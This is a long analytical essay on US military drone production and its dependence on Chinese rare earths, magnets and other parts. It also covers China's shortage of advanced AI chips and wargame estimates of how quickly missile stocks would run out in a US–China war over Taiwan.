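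The government is trying to pay for new capacity as well as new drones. In May it was negotiating to finance factory expansions at Neros and two other companies, Performance Drone Works and Unusual Machines. DroneXL (2026) reports that some of the deals could give the government part ownership. These investments address the right problem, but they will probably affect the third and fourth rounds more than the second, because a new motor plant takes longer to build than a drone assembly line.

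### The talks with General Motors and Ford

The Pentagon is also looking for help outside the drone industry. Before the war with Iran, it had begun asking General Motors, Ford and other manufacturers whether they could shift quickly to defence work, according to Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026). On 24 November the Wall Street Journal reported new talks about drones. Prokerala's *Pentagon eyes automakers for drone parts* says these talks also include Magna International, a Canadian maker of car parts, and cover motors, engines and sensors. The talks are preliminary and nobody has signed anything.

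The carmakers would supply parts to drone companies, which would assemble the drones. This makes sense because the shortage is in parts. But the motors GM is considering are closer in size to a riding lawn mower's, while an FPV drone's motor fits in the palm of a hand. GM's motors would presumably go into larger aircraft and wouldn't relieve the shortage that delayed the first round.

Chilton (2026), in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*, reports that the carmakers worry about low margins, unsteady demand and how making weapons would affect their reputations. They hesitate because current orders would bring in little revenue. If GM made all four motors for each of 200,000 small drones and sold them at $50 per motor, it would take in $40 million, compared with its 2024 revenue of about $187 billion. The Pentagon is trying to make the work more attractive by combining the needs of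 several services into larger contracts, and it estimates that the market for military drones could reach $30 billion.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain in US* (2026) summarises an article by Zhang Guoxi of Sichuan International Studies University in the state-affiliated Global Times. Zhang argues that the United States lost its smaller suppliers and skilled workers, as well as its assembly lines, over decades of moving production abroad, and that neither Drone Dominance nor investment in drone companies can replace them quickly. Zhang says the Pentagon is therefore turning to automakers to "borrow a hen to lay eggs". Zhang has an interest in describing American industry as weak, but the late deliveries support the point about suppliers.

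Carmakers built aircraft and tanks in the Second World War after the government had stopped civilian car production. In peacetime a carmaker can refuse military work, and any engineers it assigns to drone motors are unavailable for next year's electric car. The November talks are therefore a poor test of what GM and Ford could do in a war, but they suggest that the United States won't have converted much of its car industry before one starts.

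### Are the first 200,000 the hardest?

Metz told Reuters that getting from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than expanding afterwards will be. One reason is that a company won't build a motor plant without customers, and a drone maker can't promise cheap drones until it has a supply of cheap motors. The first orders have to get both kinds of production started, but they are small and expensive because the plants don't exist yet. Once the plants are running, a second shift can raise output without a new building.

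Prices give some evidence that the United States can build drones cheaply. Metz aims to get below $2,000 a drone by the end of the programme, although the War Department's June statement gives a target of about $3,000. The Marine Corps has already bought about 8,000 Neros drones for $17 million, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That price and Metz's target may cover different equipment, but a large order to one experienced company seems to have brought the cost close to his goal. Metz doesn't expect to match Chinese prices, because American wages are higher.

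Planned orders roughly double each round, from 30,000 in the first to 60,000 in the second and about 110,000 in the third, if the total is to approach 200,000 by February. If orders kept doubling every six months and companies delivered on time, American output would reach Ukraine's present 500,000 a month in the second half of 2029. That would be fast growth for any industry, but the United States would still need three years to match what Ukraine makes now. A wartime government could spend more and move faster, but only if suppliers could keep up.

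Growth also depends on whether orders continue after the fourth round, the last one planned. The Pentagon doesn't intend to stockpile these drones. Metz expects units to use most of them in training within months, and estimates that proper training needs hundreds of thousands a year. This avoids storing drones that will soon be out of date, but it means that most of the 200,000 won't be available when a war begins. The $1.1 billion mainly buys trained operators and a larger drone industry, which will shrink again if the orders stop. The committee's chairman, Senator Roger Wicker, said that steady demand would have to continue for "quite a few years".

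### Drones for Ukraine or for the Pacific?

Critics object that the Pentagon is learning to mass-produce drones with too short a range for a war over Taiwan. In Ukraine, where two armies face each other across a front line, a drone that flies 15 kilometres can reach enemy troops, guns and supply trucks. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. American bases on Okinawa are more than 600 kilometres from Taiwan, and Guam is more than 2,500.

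Metz largely conceded the point when Senator Mazie Hirono raised it. He said that because of the distances in the Indo-Pacific, many of the first-person drones "don't apply for many of the missions". Marks agreed that the armed forces need one-way attack drones that fly much further than those they are designing, and offered to discuss DAWG's work on them in a classified session.

The objection is strong, but small drones could still help defend Taiwan. Troops defending a beach could fly them at landing craft in the last few kilometres before shore, and at vehicles once they landed. Those troops would be mostly Taiwanese, and the drones would have to be on the island before the war, since ships might not be able to deliver more. An American factory that reached full output six months into a blockade would do little for them.

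West argues that the investment will carry over to larger drones, because they use many of the same batteries, motors and sensors. That is probably true of cameras, radios and flight computers, but less true of the airframe, which is much bigger, and of propulsion, because a LUCAS has a piston engine instead of four small electric motors. The Pentagon has added an extra round for "bomber" drones. The second round included a deep-strike category, but its long-distance test was only 15 kilometres.

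Longer-range drones also cost more. The $1.1 billion budget would buy 220,000 FPV drones at $5,000 each, or about 31,000 LUCAS drones at $35,000. In the Pacific, the LUCAS drones would probably be more useful despite their smaller number, because they could reach ports, airfields and ships that FPV drones could not. For a war over Taiwan, the share of the proposed $17 billion that goes to aircraft of LUCAS's size will therefore matter more than whether the FPV makers catch up on their orders.

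## How far does each side's production depend on the other?

American companies delivered their first Drone Dominance orders late largely because they couldn't buy enough parts made outside China. China needs foreign machines and chips to build and run its most advanced AI. In a war, each country would probably stop selling to the other, so the balance would depend on how soon each ran short and how long each took to find replacements.

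### How a small part can stop a production line

A drone factory can't make up for a missing motor by fitting a second battery. If each drone needs one frame, one battery and four motors, the scarcest part sets monthly output:

drones = the smallest of: frames, batteries, motors ÷ 4

A plant that gets 10,000 frames, 10,000 batteries and 12,000 motors a month can finish 3,000 four-motor drones. More frames wouldn't raise output, but another 4,000 motors would add 1,000 drones. The plant needs 40,000 motors a month to run at full output, 28,000 more than it gets, so a reserve of 56,000 would cover the shortfall for only two months.

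The price of a part is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose each drone contains 20 grams of magnets at $100 a kilogram, or $2 worth. A tenfold price increase would add only $18 to the cost of each drone, but the manufacturer can't build the drone without the magnets.

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had moved most of its supply chain out of China but still got its batteries there. It rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring.

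### From rare-earth ore to a magnet

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, used mainly in strong magnets. Sanderson explains in the RUSI paper *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026) that they are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate on a commercial scale. Miners dig up ore that contains many rare earths and turn it into a concentrate. A separation plant then isolates each element, which can take hundreds of chemical stages. Other plants make the separated material into metal, mix it with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, and press and heat it into magnets.

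Neodymium magnets of this kind drive most small electric motors, but they weaken when hot. Manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to prevent that in car motors and missile controls. Some missiles use samarium-cobalt magnets, which tolerate more heat. According to Fulco, in *Debrief*, the US Geological Survey recently named samarium the most vulnerable critical mineral. Its uses are almost entirely military, including the F-35 fighter and the Tomahawk missile.

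Dysprosium is scarce because most ores contain little of it. In bastnasite, the main ore at California's Mountain Pass mine, it makes up about 0.03 percent of the rare earths, so a plant would have to process more than three tonnes of them to get one kilogram of dysprosium. Clays in Myanmar are the largest source of the heavier rare earths, and China itself relies on them.

### From minerals to a quadcopter

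War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) divides a quadcopter into eight groups of parts: airframe, radio link, payload, flight computer and software, battery, camera, motors with rotors, and navigation. It counts about 36 American companies that 3D-print drone parts and 17 that make flight computers or their software. These counts don't measure output, and the parts have long supply chains.

For the battery, chemical plants refine graphite, lithium and other materials. Cell makers coat them onto metal foil and seal them into cells, and another plant joins the cells into a pack with a circuit that controls charging. The motor needs magnets, steel and copper wire, which workers or machines wind into tight coils. For the electronics, factories mount chips on bare circuit boards to make the flight controller, which keeps the drone level, and the speed controllers, which drive the motors.

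| Material or part | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Rare-earth mining, 2024 | 69% |
| Rare-earth separation and refining | about 90% |
| Neodymium magnets | about 92% |
| Graphite, 2024 | nearly 80% |
| Battery cells | more than 75% |
| Bare circuit boards | about 60% |
| Drone flight controllers | more than 75% |
| Gallium, 2024 | 99% |
| Tungsten mining, 2024 | 83% |

The mining and gallium figures come from the US Geological Survey, as cited by the National Mining Association. Those for magnets, circuit boards and flight controllers come from LB.ua's *Tougher than the NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a Ukrainian investor. The article doesn't explain how they were measured. The magnet figure is plausible, since the Pentagon's drone document puts China's share at over 85 percent before 2020.

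### How many American weapons contain Chinese minerals?

The most quoted estimate comes from *Rock to Rocket*, a 2025 study by Govini, which sells supply-chain software to the Pentagon. The study covers antimony, gallium, germanium, tungsten and tellurium, which are not rare earths. Govini found 80,006 parts containing at least one of these elements in 1,908 weapon systems, or 77.7 percent of all American systems. The share was highest in the Navy, at 91.6 percent. For example, germanium goes into the lenses of the Javelin missile's thermal sight, and gallium into the radar of new destroyers.

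A destroyer counts as affected if any of its thousands of parts contains one of the minerals, so the 77.7 percent figure measures how widely the minerals are used, not how many weapons the United States would be unable to build.

Govini then traced every possible route from mine to finished part, through up to six tiers of suppliers, and reports that 88 percent include at least one Chinese supplier. That is about what chance would produce. If 28 percent of the firms at each of six tiers were Chinese, matching China's share of world manufacturing, and routes combined firms at random, 86 percent of routes would include at least one Chinese firm. Govini also counted possible routes rather than tonnes. A company might have nine routes through China and one through Canada, and the Canadian one might supply everything it needs or almost nothing.

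Govini's study of antimony is more useful because it measures quantities. For the F-16 fighter, the Minuteman III missile and two classes of ship, only 19 percent of the antimony needed was available outside China's supply chain. China mines about 60 percent of the world's antimony, and nearly a third of the antimony first processed in other countries ends up in Chinese refineries. The Deep Dive's *China’s Gallium Dominance Threatens 11,000 US Defense Components, Analysis Finds* (2025) reports that a separate CSIS analysis found gallium in more than 11,000 military parts, with a Chinese supplier in nearly 85 percent of the supply chains.

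### China's export controls since 2023

China has added export controls in stages, most of them on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Tom's Hardware, it began with gallium and germanium during the dispute over American and European restrictions on semiconductors.

| Start or announcement | Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
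| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including samarium and dysprosium | In force |
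| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, battery technology, industrial diamonds and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

The October 2025 rules were by far the broadest. They would have covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). A German company that put a Chinese magnet in a motor could have needed Beijing's permission to sell the motor to an American customer. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused these rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to firms owned by blacklisted companies, according to Pillsbury, an American law firm.

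The truce left much of China's export control system in place. JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* says that the ban on sales to American military users stayed in effect. The mining publication Skillings (2026) reports that the February controls also continued. In October 2025 Washington said that China had promised to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After the two presidents met again in May 2026, the White House mentioned only an agreement to address shortages. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets this as tacit acceptance of the licensing system.

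The one-year pauses were due to end in November 2026, and China extended both by only two months. On 9 November the commerce ministry moved the deadline for the October 2025 rules to 10 January, AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington also formalised its side of the truce, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). On 24 November China extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The short extensions let Beijing maintain the threat of export controls while the two governments negotiate.

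### Effects on prices and deliveries

So far the controls have caused delays and higher prices rather than a general halt. British companies complained mainly of late deliveries. Sanderson found that the April 2025 rules barely reduced China's exports of finished magnets over the full year, but exports of unfinished heavy rare earths fell, especially to Japan and the United States. This pattern suits Beijing, which keeps the profitable magnet business and makes it harder for others to produce their own.

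Late deliveries can still stop a factory. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran out of magnets. That August, the Wall Street Journal reported that a supplier of drone parts to the American military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. Another company was offered samarium at 60 times the usual price.

The prices the Pentagon paid for parts rose much less. Govini compared the prices of the same parts before the December 2024 ban and in the three months after it. Prices rose 6 percent for parts with gallium, 4.5 percent for those with antimony and 1.6 percent for those with germanium, compared with 1.4 percent for other parts. But three months is too short to show the full effect, because suppliers were still using old stock and many had agreed prices in advance. In March 2026, as the war in Iran used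 up munitions, S&P Global quoted a mining expert who said mineral stockpiles were dwindling.

China granted licences throughout this period. A government at war would presumably refuse them all, so peacetime price rises can't show how much American production would fall.

### How long would replacements take?

Some remedies could begin to help within weeks, while others would take longer than most wars. These are rough estimates:

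| Remedy | Time before it helps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a stockpile | Days or weeks | It runs out |
| Redesigning a part to use another material | Months to several years | Worse performance and new tests |
| Building a separation or magnet plant | 2 to 5 years | Experienced staff and a supply of ore |
| Recovering a metal at an existing mine or smelter | 3 to 5 years | Cost and permits |
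| Opening a new mine | Often more than 10 years | Permits and finance |

Stockpiling is cheap for metals that the United States uses in small amounts. The country consumes roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so even at $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year reserve would cost about $40 million, less than a twentieth of the Drone Dominance budget. Yet Govini found no government stockpile of gallium, tellurium, magnesium or graphite. American companies can buy gallium while the ban is paused, but China still forbids them to supply it to the military.

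Substitutes usually perform worse. Ferrite magnets, for example, contain no rare earths but are much weaker, so a motor that uses them has to be heavier, and the drone carries less or flies a shorter distance. Chinese magnet makers are themselves using less of the heavier rare earths, though Sanderson warns that this takes time and may be physically impossible for some uses.

New sources outside China are developing slowly. According to Forecast International's *Critical Minerals* (2026), the United States has refined no gallium since 1987 and has no working tungsten mine. Govini describes a plan to recover 40 tonnes of gallium and 30 tonnes of germanium a year from zinc waste in Tennessee. Govini says this would nearly make up for China's exports, but China exported 94 tonnes of gallium in 2022, more than twice the planned amount. Progress has been faster with tellurium. After a copper mine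 in Utah began recovering it, America's dependence on imports fell from 95 percent in 2019 to 25 percent in 2023.

The Australian company Lynas produced 8 tonnes of the heavier rare earths dysprosium and terbium in the first quarter of 2026, while thousands of tonnes are required each year, according to the blogger williamdavid in *The Countdown Clock*. At that rate Lynas would make 32 tonnes a year, enough for 800 tonnes of heat-resistant magnets if the two metals make up 4 percent of each magnet. At two kilograms of magnets per car, that would supply only 400,000 electric cars, but it would be enough for a large number of missiles.

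Drones need little magnet material as well. World output of neodymium magnets exceeds 200,000 tonnes a year, so even the 8 percent made outside China comes to at least 16,000 tonnes. Six million quadcopters with 20 grams of magnets each would use 120 tonnes. A wartime government could take that much from car and appliance makers. It would be harder to get magnets of the right shape and grade to enough motor factories, and most motor factories are in China too. Japan, the largest magnet producer outside China, also depends on Chinese materials, and Beijing placed controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026.

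The United States could therefore probably protect its most important weapons from a mineral embargo if it rationed early and had reserves for the first year or two. Replacing the mass-produced parts made from those minerals would be much harder.

### The Pentagon's rule on drone parts

Washington is trying to create a supply of those parts by refusing to buy Chinese ones. McNabb (2026) reports in *The White House Wants Drone Dominance* that on 20 July 2026 President Trump ordered new rules that will make defence contractors trace every part back to its raw materials. Forecast International adds that the government will stop issuing waivers for Chinese minerals and components on 1 January 2027. Three days after the order, the Pentagon revised its supply rules for Drone Dominance. According to Stone, their ultimate goal is now "a wholly domestic" supply chain.

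For now, most parts are still allowed to come from allies. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* sets out the timetable as it stood in April. Since August 2026, companies have had to assemble motors and battery packs outside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. From February 2027 the restriction will also cover magnets, motor windings and battery cells, and from August 2027 an American entity must control the flight controller's software. In several areas these deadlines are earlier than those in American law, which, according to LB.ua, had never banned Chinese motors in small drones.

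Metz told Stone that "the vast majority" of the drones bought in an earlier phase probably had Chinese motors. If so, American companies were late even when they could use the cheapest and most plentiful motors in the world, and the next orders will be harder to fill. The Cipher Brief carries the criticism that the supply chains the rule requires "simply do not exist". It also reports that many companies had spent heavily stockpiling parts before they knew whether they would win an order.

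The government is also raising the cost of imports. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) sets a 100 percent tariff on drones over 25 kilograms and on certain parts, and a 25 percent tariff on smaller drones. A 25 percent tariff on further parts begins in February 2027. Companies that build approved factories in the United States can import parts without paying these tariffs during construction.

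The Pentagon discussed financing with drone companies in May and has since conditionally promised Performance Drone Works $820 million to expand component production, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. Roblin describes the funding as an $800 million loan and reports that the Army is also trying to set up its own component production, called SkyFoundry.

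The rule reduces output now in exchange for output that would continue in a war. Suppose a company could build 10,000 drones a month with Chinese parts but only 5,000 without them. If war cut off China and the company had three months of parts in stock, it would build 30,000 drones and then none. A company that didn't use Chinese parts would take six months to build 30,000 but could keep producing, so the rule would yield more drones only if the war lasted longer than six months. The Pentagon could also buy a large reserve of Chinese motors, which keep for years and contain no software, but its rules do not allow this.

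### China's shortage of advanced chips

China's main dependence is in semiconductors. Chipmaking machines project patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. American pressure has kept these machines out of China since 2018. Chinese factories can use older machines and expose the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. American and Japanese companies supply many of the other chipmaking tools.

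China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had a working prototype, though it had not yet produced usable chips. The government wanted it to produce them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China may therefore take longer to replace ASML's machines than the United States would take to build magnet plants.

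RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China's chip shortage limits how widely it can use AI more than it limits the quality of its best model. The paper puts the American share of world AI computing power at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1, although its text gives the ratio as roughly 10 to 1. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their strongest models, so China can concentrate enough of its smaller supply on one project to train a strong model.

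Suppose the leader has 640,000 chips and the rival 100,000, and training a top model occupies 80,000 for three months. Both can train one, but if each remaining chip runs five AI engineers, the leader has 2.8 million at work during those months and the rival has 100,000. Once training ends, the leader has 3.2 million and the rival 500,000. The rival's model may be just as good, but the leader can test over six times as many weapon designs or search that many more satellite images.

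These figures date from spring 2025. Some of the commentary predicted that China would match American models that year, but the gap at the end of 2026 is still several months. The shares may have changed too, since American companies have built many data centres and President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

Chinese firms have also found ways around the restrictions. RAND says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei through another Chinese company. Together the dies provided as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. Chinese firms stockpiled several years' worth of advanced memory after news of a planned ban leaked months in advance. Using more chips can also compensate for weaker ones, since 300,000 of Huawei's best might match 100,000 of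 Nvidia's, but this takes more electricity and harder engineering.

A chip shortage would harm China's weapons production less than its AI. Small drones and factory machines mostly use older kinds of chip, which China can make itself, and good guidance software runs on small computers. The shortage would matter most if research by millions of AIs decides who wins wars, as Aschenbrenner expects.

China's supply of heavier rare earths is another weak point. Much of it comes from northern Myanmar, where a rebel army captured the main mining area in late 2024 and disrupted exports. But the mines are just across a land border from China, so the United States could not easily cut them off.

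### Chinese equipment in American data centres

The leader's AI also depends on the rival's factories. Data centres need transformers to bring electricity to the right voltage, batteries to cover interruptions, and power electronics to control the flow. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, finds that China dominates the supply of much of this equipment and that the United States can't quickly do without it.

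The shortage is already slowing construction. The wait for a transformer has grown from eight to ten weeks before 2020 to well over a year. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 12 percent by 2028. About 40 million transformers, roughly half of those in the country, are past their expected life. A ban on Chinese equipment would lengthen the wait, and Benich and colleagues think such an overreaction could be a greater danger than Beijing.

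They recommend strict control of networked parts that contain software, such as battery management systems, because someone could use an update to shut them down. Plain battery cells and solar panels carry less risk, so the United States could keep buying them from China. The same distinction would make sense for drones, since a flight controller can hide malicious code and a motor can't.

Equipment already running limits the damage from an embargo. A transformer lasts for decades and an AI chip for several years, so both countries could keep using the data centres they had when trade stopped, unless someone sabotaged them. But an army uses up its drones within weeks and needs new motors and batteries for every replacement. An embargo would therefore slow the growth of AI on both sides over several years, but could cut American drone output within months.

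## Would a US–China war last long enough for production to matter?

An embargo on motors, or a car plant that takes a year to convert, affects a war only if the fighting lasts long enough. The best-known war games about Taiwan stop after three or four weeks. In 2026, American forces used about half their stock of some missiles in a 39-day campaign against Iran. But armies can keep fighting after their best weapons run out, so a missile shortage doesn't by itself determine how long a war lasts.

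### When output overtakes stocks

Each month of war, factories add to the weapons that each side had on the first day:

total supply after t months = starting stock + monthly output × t

Suppose the AI leader starts with 12,000 missiles and builds 500 a month, while its rival starts with 6,000 and builds 1,500 a month.

| Month | Leader's total supply | Rival's total supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
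| 3 | 13,500 | 10,500 |
| 6 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 12 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| 24 | 24,000 | 42,000 |

The rival starts 6,000 missiles behind but makes 1,000 more a month than the leader, so it catches up at month 6. Stocks still matter long after that, since even after a year the leader's initial stock makes up two-thirds of all the missiles it has had.

Fairly small changes in these assumptions greatly change when the rival catches up. If the rival, like the leader, builds only 500 missiles a month until its converted civilian plants open at month 9, it catches up at month 15 instead of month 6. If better AI makes each of the leader's missiles worth two of the rival's, it catches up at month 36. If each is worth three, the rival never catches up, because the leader's 500 missiles a month are then worth as much as the rival's 1,500.

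This calculation counts the missiles each side has received, not the ones it has left. A leader that stays ahead for six months could destroy ships, launchers or factories in that time, and under the combat equations such an early advantage tends to grow.

### How long missiles last in war games

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. According to CSIS's summary, the think tank ran the game 24 times, and the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members.

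Most runs of the CSIS wargame on Taiwan covered three to four weeks of fighting, in turns of three and a half days, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The designers assumed that no troops or supplies could reach Taiwan once the war had started. The game covers only the first battle and ends when the designers stop it, so it can't show when the two governments would stop fighting.

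The game is more informative about missiles. In every run, American forces used all their Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) in less than a week, The Maritime Executive reports. On average, they had also fired every JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile for land targets, by day 9. *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a later set of slides by Cancian, Cancian and colleagues, uses stock estimates for 2028. It gives three to seven days for the LRASM but about 30 for the longer-range version of the JASSM, so the LRASM result is firmer than the JASSM result. The slides assume 440 LRASMs, and American factories make 115 a year, so players used nearly four years of output in a week.

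Other games are even shorter. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick ran one for a House committee that covered only the first six days of the war. In the second half, the Chinese team banned exports to the United States of older chips and chemicals used in explosives. Such a ban could do a lot of damage over a year, but it can't affect a game that ends three days later.

In a much longer simulation in the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026), American stocks near the fighting run out after about 25 days, and the whole supply system fails by about day 120. The missile shortage appears to ease in the later weeks, but only because so many of the ships and aircraft that would have fired the missiles are gone. Heritage calls this the "Launcher Paradox". The simulation relies on public estimates of stocks and on fixed rates of resupply, so the dates are rough,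 and Heritage has only moderate confidence in them.

All these games describe American shortages in more detail than Chinese ones. The Pentagon classifies its inventories, but its published budgets list how many missiles it has bought, and China publishes nothing similar. Chinese forces would also fire thousands of missiles, and nobody outside China knows how soon they would run short.

### What the war with Iran used up

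The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 39 days before a ceasefire in April. It shows how quickly the United States used several missiles in wartime that it would also need against China. The stock and usage figures below are CSIS estimates. TWZ reports the Tomahawk figures, Small Wars Journal the Patriot figures, and *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) the figures for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. The output figures come from Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

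| Missile | Stock before the war | Used in 39 days | Time the full stock would last at that rate | Recent annual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | about 3,100 | over 1,000 | about 4 months | under 200 |
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 9 to 12 weeks | about 650, half of it for allies |
| THAAD interceptor | about 360 | 190–290 | 7 to 11 weeks | 96 |

In under six weeks of war with Iran, American ships fired more than five years' worth of Tomahawks at recent production rates. Yet CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded that enough missiles remained for any plausible continuation of the war, because use had fallen sharply after the first days. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but a week into the war its drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent. Once Iran's air defences had collapsed,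 American aircraft could fly closer and drop cheap guided bombs.

Against China, the US would use munitions faster at first than it did against Iran, and its rate of use would probably fall more slowly. American forces fired about 1,100 JASSMs at Iran, or 28 a day. Defense Daily reports that players in the CSIS games on Taiwan used about 4,000 in three weeks, or 190 a day. CNAS (2026) points out that China has far more military targets than Iran, and that they are harder to hit and recover faster.

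The shortage has already affected American decisions. The Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and in July President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a lack of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). By November, American forces had used about two-thirds of their prewar Patriots, according to a newer CSIS count summarised in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

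Rebuilding missile stocks will be slow. Park expects JASSM stocks to recover within about a year, THAAD stocks by the end of 2029 and Tomahawk stocks only in late 2030. The Tomahawks in the 2027 budget would not begin to arrive until March 2030. A wartime government would skip some of the paperwork and add night shifts. Even so, most of the complex missiles that reached American forces in the first two years of a war would be ones the Pentagon had ordered before the war.

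### Fighting without the best missiles

A country that runs out of long-range missiles still has other weapons. Mark Cancian of CSIS told Federal News Network (2026) that the United States would then have to use medium- and short-range weapons, which put the ships and aircraft that fire them in more danger. A bomb with a satellite guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, but the aircraft dropping it has to fly much closer to Chinese air defences.

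After the first month, then, American forces might have plenty of bombs but lose aircraft and ships much faster, and those are the hardest things to replace. In the CSIS games, the United States lost 15 destroyers and other large surface warships. American yards could build at most three a year, and Cancian and colleagues estimate that replacing all 15 would take 15 years. Replacing the lost stealth fighters would take five to eight years. Even in a war of several years, each side would fight mostly with the major warships and aircraft it had at the start, plus whatever its yards and depots could repair.

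China would have the same problem with destroyers and stealth fighters, though to a lesser degree, because its shipyards are much larger. Both sides would therefore rely more on weapons that factories can make in weeks, such as drones, decoys, mines and simple cruise missiles, and these are what China's industrial base is best at making.

### Reasons to expect a short war

Chinese officers have favoured short wars since the early 1990s, when they saw how quickly an American-led coalition beat Iraq. Under their doctrine, they prepare for intense "local wars" near China's borders and aim to win before an outside power can bring in its full strength. Heritage describes "systems-destruction warfare", in which Chinese forces would strike ports, airfields and depots to break American endurance early. If China took Taiwan within a few weeks, the United States would have to accept the result or start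 a much harder war to reverse it.

American planning has often assumed short wars too. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that after the Cold War the Pentagon prepared for two limited regional wars, probably against Iraq and North Korea. It expected both to be fairly short and bought far fewer missiles. Some current Pentagon concepts also depend on a fast, paralysing attack. Gady's *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?* (2025) imagines the Pentagon applying them in a war over Taiwan, where its opening strikes aim more than 33,000 guided weapons at 8,500 places. That is over six times the number of long-range missiles that players typically used in three weeks of the CSIS games.

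Doctrine is weak evidence of how long a war would last, because it describes the war each side wants, and almost every state that starts a war hopes to finish it quickly. China also has an older tradition of planning for long wars. In 1938, Mao Zedong argued in *On Protracted War* that a weaker China could beat Japan by drawing out the fighting until Japan was exhausted. China now keeps very large reserves of oil and grain, which would help it through a long blockade, though they also protect it from price shocks in peacetime.

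Nuclear weapons give both governments a better reason to stop early. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a long, full-scale war against each other. India and Pakistan fought for less than three months in 1999 and for four days in May 2025, and they kept the fighting limited both times. A war could also end early by going nuclear. Three runs of the war games described in a CSIS report, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), ended in a nuclear holocaust. According to the report, some analysts think China might abandon its policy of never using nuclear weapons first if an invasion of Taiwan was about to fail.

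### Reasons to expect a long one

Three American and European strategists have argued that a war would probably be long. Andrew Krepinevich, in *Protracted Great-Power War* (2020), says that fear of nuclear escalation could lengthen a war. Each side would avoid the attacks most likely to end the fighting quickly, such as strikes on the other's leaders or nuclear forces, because those are also the most likely to provoke a nuclear response. If neither side would accept defeat, they could keep fighting for years without such attacks.

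In *Getting Ready for a Long War with China* (2022), Hal Brands argues that a US–China war could be long because great powers can absorb a lost battle and raise new forces, and both governments would see Taiwan as too important to give up after one defeat. Iskander Rehman, in *Planning for Protraction* (2023), draws on several centuries of great-power wars to argue that the outcome of a long war depends on how well armed forces adapt, how resilient each economy and society is, and how well each side manages its allies. A large industrial base helps most with resilience.

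RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, has studied long wars twice. *War with China* (Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, 2016) compared mild and severe wars, short and long, in 2015 and 2025. It projected that America's military advantage would shrink so much by 2025 that a war could be long, destructive and inconclusive. In that case, economic costs, domestic politics and other countries' reactions might matter more than the fighting, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. The study still concluded that China "could not win, and might lose" a severe war in 2025, which a review for the Lowy Institute called contestable. The missile shortages of 2026 make that judgement look optimistic.

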